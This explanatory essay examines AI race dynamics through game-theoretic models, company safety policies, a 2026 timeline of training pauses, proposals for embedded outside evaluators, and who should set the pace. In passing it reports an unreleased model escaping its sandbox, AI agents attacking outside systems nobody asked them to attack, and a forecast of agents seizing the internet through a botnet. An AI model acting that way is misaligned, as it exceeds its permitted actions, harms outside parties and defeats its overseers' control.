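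The ban partly answers the replaceability argument. Clients can easily replace one architect who refuses, but the ban leaves them fewer replacements to choose from. Architects outside the institute can still take the work. AI researchers have no professional body with this kind of authority over them.

Refusing can also lead to different work. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, was on a team that hoped to improve the programs that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. After talking to community organisers, she came to think that even a fairer program would help sustain an unjust system. The team instead built a tool to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

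Joining a project makes more sense when the insider has real power over the product and the same product would be built without her. An engineer who can block a release has that power, while one who writes memos that nobody reads lacks it and still lends the project her good name. It helps if she decides before joining what would make her leave, because her salary, friendships and pride in the work will later give her reasons to stay.

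### A game between two companies

The replaceability argument assumes that refusing to do the work won't change how the replacement behaves. That is reasonable for George, whose decision won't alter the other chemist's zeal, but less so for a large company, because its rivals watch what it does and respond.

In a hypothetical game, two companies each choose between pacing and racing. Each gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. These numbers represent everything a company cares about, including profit and safety. The table shows one company's payoffs, and its last row covers a variation on the game.

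| The company's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone also endangers the racer | 2.5 | 2 |

In the original game, a company always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both paced, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this model as a central assumption of those who want their own side to race, and rejects it.

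Now suppose that an unsafe system also endangers its maker, which cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A company that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are now both stable, because neither company can gain by changing alone.

A company's best choice depends on the probability p that it thinks its rival will pace. Pacing has an expected value of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing has an expected value of 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two thirds. A company that gives its rival a 50% chance of pacing races, because it expects 2 from pacing and 2.25 from racing, but at 80% it paces, because those values become 2.6 and 2.4.

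Two companies could therefore race even though both want to pace, because each doubts the other. Inspections that raised each company's confidence in the other from 50% to 80% would solve the problem without making either less selfish. Catching a cheat quickly also helps, because the honest company can speed up before it has lost much. If this raised its payoff from 1 to 1.5, it would need only 50% confidence to pace.

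In the original game, inspections alone would not stop the race, because even a company certain that its rival was pacing would earn 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a fine of more than 1 for racing. So trust and verification are sufficient only if the companies already fear an unsafe system enough to pace when their rival does, and otherwise somebody has to enforce the rule.

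### Which game are they playing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The researchers assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The countries race if they fear catastrophe little compared with losing the race, and both pause if they fear it enough. Between these cases there is often a "Trust" region, which resembles the game with the 2.5. In another region, called "Subversion", the leader pauses but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

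Whether governments pause depends in practice on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements as signs that fear of superintelligence is growing. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But their model also helps explain why others oppose a prohibition, since a government that thinks the danger is small will see a pause as a pointless sacrifice.

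*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear won't stop the race, because a catastrophe would hit every competitor no matter who caused it. If a rival's unsafe system would kill me as surely as my own, fear of dying gives me no reason to let the rival go first. Like the replaceability argument, this one holds only if the danger would be equally great without me. If a second racer adds to the danger, or if my slowing down leads the rival to slow down, my choice still affects my chances of survival.

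People often make the same argument about competition between countries. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will", but disputes that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

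A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e multiplied by its safety level s, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

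s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these cases, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Enmity here also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing to a rival has an enmity of only 0.1. Five such teams would take every precaution if none of them knew any team's capability, including its own.

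Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's progress. If two teams can see that they are almost level, both know that a small cut in safety could decide who wins.

The economics paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) tests parts of this picture with different assumptions. It finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. It also confirms that having more competitors is dangerous, because when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety.

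Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might shorten the time between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, a company that speeds up gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. Three competing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose some of the other inputs himself, so these figures illustrate the effect of that incentive and don't predict what will happen.

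In Gan's model, if only one company follows the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. So restraint by one company has some value, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. He adds that rivals may not respond this way if the prize for winning is structured differently.

### When selfish companies can pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that care only about their profits. Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to one and change that speed over time, while safety research advances at a constant speed g. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

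The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Below the lower cut-off, the firms cannot sustain a joint policy of pacing. Between the two, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the game with the 2.5. Above the higher cut-off, pacing is stable but constant racing is not. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both stable at a constant disaster rate of 0.9. If safety research sped up to three quarters of full speed, the cut-offs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing would no longer be stable at that rate. Even someone who expects companies to be entirely selfish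 therefore has a reason to fund safety research.

Between the cut-offs, a firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that races whatever happens loses its lead, and its total payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. Although the loss is small, a firm that cares only about profit won't accept it.

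Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that reveals new models only at release can build a lead in secret, and the lead grows with the delay before release. At some levels of danger, pacing is possible only if this delay is short. Inspectors would therefore need to see the models that firms use internally as well as those they sell.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, which seems to contradict this, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down together and punish a cheat by racing, as long as they can see what the others are doing. Their model fits real companies better, because real companies make new decisions every few months. Gan considers another kind of openness, in which companies publish every discovery immediately. Nobody can then get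 ahead, so in his model the race slows to the pace it would have under a common rule. In reality companies keep some research private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

An experiment suggests that people are less calculating than any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

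Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this effect was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and volunteers in a short game may behave differently from chief executives. Even so, the results support the idea that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's.

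### Pressures inside the companies

The payoffs in these games are simpler than the motives of the people who run AI companies. In his speech at the Vatican, Olah said every frontier developer, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can "conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and the "older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition".

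Agreements can address some reasons for racing to build AI more easily than others. A rule that binds every company protects each of them from losing customers to a less careful rival. It does much less to restrain people driven by pride, because someone who wants to be remembered as the first to build superintelligence gains nothing from sharing the achievement. Governments that fear a foreign rival may not allow their companies to accept such a rule.

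Olah thinks that these pressures influence even people who mean well, and he asks for critics outside the companies who will tell them when they are failing. The pressures don't excuse an executive who says that the incentives left no choice, because incentives can make a choice harder without making it impossible. We blame a manager who hides a dangerous fault, for example, even if she was under pressure to meet a sales target.

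### Does a careful company do more good in front?

Some companies say they take part in the race in order to make it safer. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they argue, it is better for careful people to be among those who build it, which is the older chemist's advice to George applied to a whole company. A company with the most capable models can study their dangers first, show that precautions are affordable, and speak to governments with more authority than a company that has fallen behind.

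The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the claim some support. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a team that doubles its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 can also double its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. Some company will be in front, and it matters whether that company uses its lead to take precautions.

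But a careful company that takes the lead may make its rivals more reckless, since people in the experiment tended to take more risks when they fell behind. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy and takes time and money away from safety research. The second paper also warns that the least cautious competitor may determine the outcome. If so, a careful leader can protect the public only by persuading that competitor to be more careful, helping governments restrain it, or developing defences against what it builds.

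A new company also adds a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. A careful newcomer would lower the overall risk only if it reduced the danger by more than its arrival increased it. But if an existing company closed, its engineers and customers would mostly go to its rivals, which might leave fewer but less careful competitors. None of these models shows which effect would be larger.

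The argument for staying in front can also justify racing from any position. A company that is behind can say it has to catch up before it can influence anyone, and one that is ahead can say it has to protect its lead. To avoid this, a company could say in advance how much of its lead it will give up and what test results would make it do so. If it has a six-month lead and spends three of those months making a model safer, it has used the lead as it said it would, but if it spends all six training the next model, outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that only wants to win.

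## What have AI companies done about slowing down?

A company can say that AI development should slow down, promise to slow down in certain circumstances, or actually delay some of its work. Statements are easy to make, and a promise binds a company only if breaking it would seriously hurt the company. Only a delay gives safety researchers more time. Before the summer of 2026, AI companies had mostly made statements and promises.

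### Two public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no frontier developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. But OpenAI had not agreed to the letter's request, and outsiders cannot distinguish a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between training runs.

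In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In May 2023 several of them, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to any specific action.

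### Promises with conditions

Anthropic made a more definite promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels according to the harm they could do, and set out the safeguards each level required, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published similar policies.

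These policies resemble the third step of the argument for restraint, that companies should hold back where safeguards lag behind a technology's power. Under them, a company whose safeguards are always ready can train as fast as it likes. Each company also writes its own thresholds, usually runs the tests, and can change the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

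Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy also committed the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

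Kaplan's reason is the replaceability argument applied to a company. It may be sound, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it made the original promise. One can say in the company's favour that a promise it expected to break was worth little, and that withdrawing it openly was more honest. But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what others did. A pause that applies only to the leader lets every company behind it carry on, and companies may disagree about who is leading.

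### The summer of 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, Amodei was still asking for tests rather than a slower pace. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could then block the release of a model that failed. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole.

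A few weeks later, at the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed a statement on the speed of AI development called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to SmarterX, a marketing site, the signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The site also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

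The statement said that every company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political means to slow everyone together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but stressed that it was for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI's leading figures increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed soon, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

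Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) is more cautious, referring only to "some" training. The difference matters because a company can stop its largest training run while continuing smaller experiments, which may teach it how to make the next large run more effective.

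The pause also did not prevent OpenAI from selling models it had already trained, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. That day Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of chips may have to choose between training new models and serving customers, so it may train less for reasons other than safety. Safety is the more likely explanation for the August pause, because it followed a serious incident.

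### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. A few days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned, writing that the industry's leaders were "gambling with our lives". Amodei says that Anthropic had long looked for a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian states, but that events of the previous few months had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough on its own.

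His first reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models are helping to build their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. If each model shortens the time needed to build a better one, there is also less time to check each model, unless safety research speeds up as much. He thinks the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

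His second reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same misalignment could do far more. Within six to twelve months, he thinks, such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for that forecast, but his more general point, that the same fault does more harm if capabilities grow and alignment stays the same, does not depend on the date. He also asks every frontier developer to act as though the incident had been its own, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

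The evidence for the first reason is harder for outsiders to assess. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research. Kinniment and her colleagues work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But better test results don't necessarily mean faster research, and outsiders would need to see inside Anthropic to know how much faster its research was going.

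Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty of misbehaviour to study in today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

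This fits Bostrom's expectation that safety work goes fastest when researchers have an advanced system to examine, and it is a good reason to think a year's delay is more useful at some times than at others. But extra time has uses besides technical research. Amodei writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023. Governments could have used six months to begin writing inspection rules, and in September 2026 nobody had yet settled what inspectors should be allowed to see.

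### Three steps, one of them taken alone

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not follow one another strictly:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
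3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the others. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step makes a later agreement easier to trust, since each company could learn from independent people whether its rivals were cheating. It does not slow anything down by itself, because a company could give evaluators a desk, a pass and every document they asked for while doubling its rate of progress.

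The second step would limit speed directly, but competition law is an obstacle. If rival car makers agreed to delay new models, the authorities would suspect a cartel, and AI companies that did the same would face similar suspicion. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

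The third step is difficult for a different reason. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei says the United States should seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls may lengthen the American lead and so give American companies more room to slow down. But they also give China a grievance and a reason to suspect that a proposal for joint restraint is another way to keep it behind.

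Amodei writes that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". That makes the proposal easier to accept but harder to test, because a company can always say it took "adequate time", whereas everyone would notice if it kept training after promising to halt.

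### Who agreed, and to what

Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis agreed too, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a sceptical post that says Amodei's word "frontier" "functions like a moat". The heads of four competing companies rarely agree in public that their industry is moving too fast. But a company can want everyone to slow down and still race until they do, because in the game of pacing and racing, even a company that intends to race would like its rivals to pace.

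President Trump preferred to press ahead. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as participants. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

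None of those measures limits how quickly capabilities improve, so the accord supports Amodei's first step but not his second. Meta's response was similar. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would require companies to let auditors in but would not limit how fast they could train.

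China's AI companies were not parties to the accord. In September, the White House separately moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't require either country to build AI more slowly.

Altman made a stronger statement at the UN Security Council in early November. He said developers should defer training AI models unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Taken literally, this would reverse the usual burden of proof, since a company would have to show that training was safe before it began, instead of others having to show that it was dangerous. But Altman did not say there who would judge the case, which leaves the decision with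 the developer.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This would cap AI's capability, whereas pacing limits how fast that capability grows. A company could reach the cap as fast as possible and then stop, or pass it slowly over twenty years. The first would leave little time to work out where the cap should be.

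### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for embedded evaluation. The evaluators would be able to observe models during training and talk directly to employees. Anthropic admits there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

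On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that the company has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to Hugging Face, the company involved in the incident that had alarmed Amodei.

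Three weeks later, METR published two reports on Anthropic, which show both the value and the limits of such access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that assesses its own models has a reason to decide a close case in its own favour, so it is useful for an outsider to say publicly that the case was close.

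The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addresses Amodei's first reason for pacing. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that people at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

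So the company can't veto a conclusion but can keep the public from seeing the evidence. Anthropic says the deletions remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. People who favour pacing have to take that reason seriously, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against the slowdown that the evaluators are meant to support. But the same reason would also protect commercial secrets, and readers have to trust METR to judge which deletions prevent a speedup and which only protect the company's business. Governments could reduce the problem by having a second body read the complete report, as a court may read evidence that it keeps from the public.

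Evaluators' funding raises another doubt. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially, yet it pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, who catch many errors and occasionally miss an enormous fraud, but those auditors at least work to published accounting standards. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and about the science of AI evaluation, and even an honest evaluator may be wrong if its tests are poor.

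### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants to improve its alignment work and the security that protects its models' parameters. It has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects.

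Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In February the company had withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but nine months later it delayed a model without waiting for them. It may have thought it met the terms of its narrower promise, since by September even its critic Dave Karpf described it as winning the race.

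The delay comes with a rule about recursive self-improvement. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Its staff and evaluators could use the time to look for faults that the model might otherwise pass on to its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Reuters pointed out that the 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

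Such a wait slows AI development by a larger proportion when development is faster, which is sensible for a speed limit. Suppose that a new model normally spends 90 days helping to build its successor. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 104 days long and reduces the pace by about 13%. A 60-day wait reduces it by 40%, and a 90-day wait halves it. If AI cut the work to 14 days, even the 14-day wait would halve the pace. The wait has less effect if the previous model can keep working during it.

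The six-week delay is modest by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. It also applies to only one company, and competitors that keep going may use the time to catch up. Still, Anthropic accepted a cost that it could have avoided. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for care is worth money.

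In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how his "Race to the Top" strategy works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This offers an alternative to the assumption that restraint only helps rivals. The strategy works best for practices that engineers admire and that require little sacrifice. It is less clear that it would work for a long delay, since ambitious engineers might prefer to join a company that was still training models.

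Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The last two would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which a delay by Anthropic alone cannot do.

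Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models during this period, and neither had promised to stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it was postponing their successor, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2. A company that delays pretraining can keep refining and selling the models it has already trained, so customers may not notice a slowdown until the next generation arrives late.

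### How an outsider could tell

A skeptic needs signs that would look different if the companies were only talking about slowing down. The last column of this table shows roughly who can see each sign now.

| What to measure | What real pacing would look like | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of one frontier training run to the start of the next | It lengthens, or at least stops shrinking | The company and any embedded evaluators |
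| Scores of successive public models on the same tests | Smaller gains per month | Anyone, but only after release |
| The gap between the best internal model and the best one on sale | The company reports it regularly | The company and any embedded evaluators |
| Share of staff and computing power devoted to safety | It rises and stays up after the delay ends | The company, unless it publishes the figures |
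| Conditions for starting the next run | The company states them in advance and waits if it fails them | Anyone, once the company publishes them |

Publicly visible signs are the least reliable. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Once a model solves almost every problem in a test, even a much better successor can't score much higher, and the flat scores might look like a slowdown. Public tests also miss whatever a company uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a model can speed up research for months before outsiders can buy it.

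Several of the better signs need a baseline. Moving 100 people to safety work is a much larger change for a company with 500 engineers than for one with 5,000. On the last day of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run planned for that month. Outsiders had no earlier published date to compare with the new one, and large projects often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips. METR's team could check the original plan. If companies published the expected start of each run a few months ahead, other people could check it too.

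The strongest evidence would be a decision that put a company at a disadvantage and that it had tied in advance to a test. OpenAI's August pause was a response to an accident, and Anthropic published no conditions for ending its delay. Anthropic could still publish some before January, for instance by naming the attacks that its security must withstand and the kinds of misbehaviour that its alignment tests must rule out. METR could then report whether the company had met them. If training begins in January without them, outsiders won't know what Anthropic did during the six-week delay.

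## Who should decide the pace?

Anthropic's executives decided to delay their next model by at least six weeks and chose what their staff would do in the meantime, and they will decide when the delay ends. If technologies carry the values of their makers, we should expect slowdowns to do so too, since people also design those. If a government limits the computing power used in any one training run, companies that have already trained a large model can keep selling it, but a newcomer cannot build one. If the government instead requires an outside evaluation that costs $20 million, a giant can easily afford it, but a start-up may close. A rule that keeps AI out of courts and hospitals for two years protects some defendants and patients but doesn't slow the laboratories.

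Pope Leo XIV writes in paragraph 107 of his encyclical that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine the morality. Even if a company gave its model admirable values and trained it at the right speed, everyone else would still depend on the company's goodwill, which might not last under a new chief executive. People who think technology is neutral can share this worry, because it is about who holds power.

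In paragraph 110, Leo calls for "disarming" AI. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, takes this to mean more than limiting weapons. She reads Leo as saying that citizens, governments, international bodies and AI builders should not leave pivotal decisions to "the tech elites alone". On this reading, the builders would share those decisions with the others rather than give them up.

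### Leaving it to the developers

Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, and they can act at once. OpenAI paused training in August without needing a new law. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. If a legislature had spent those four years on one bill, the bill would have been out of date by the time it passed.

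But knowing how dangerous something is doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people must accept. An engineer may be the only person who can estimate the chance that a dam will burst, but the families below it should still have a say in whether that chance is acceptable. Amodei seems to agree. Wagman (2026) quotes him as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" and reports his view that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future.

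In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and should not regulate itself. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which the company was preparing when he called for a slower pace. Anthropic was also boasting at the time of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

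This is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, since selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous and the money could pay for safety research. It is stronger evidence about the future, because shareholders usually expect growth and a chief executive who answers to them will find it harder to give up revenue.

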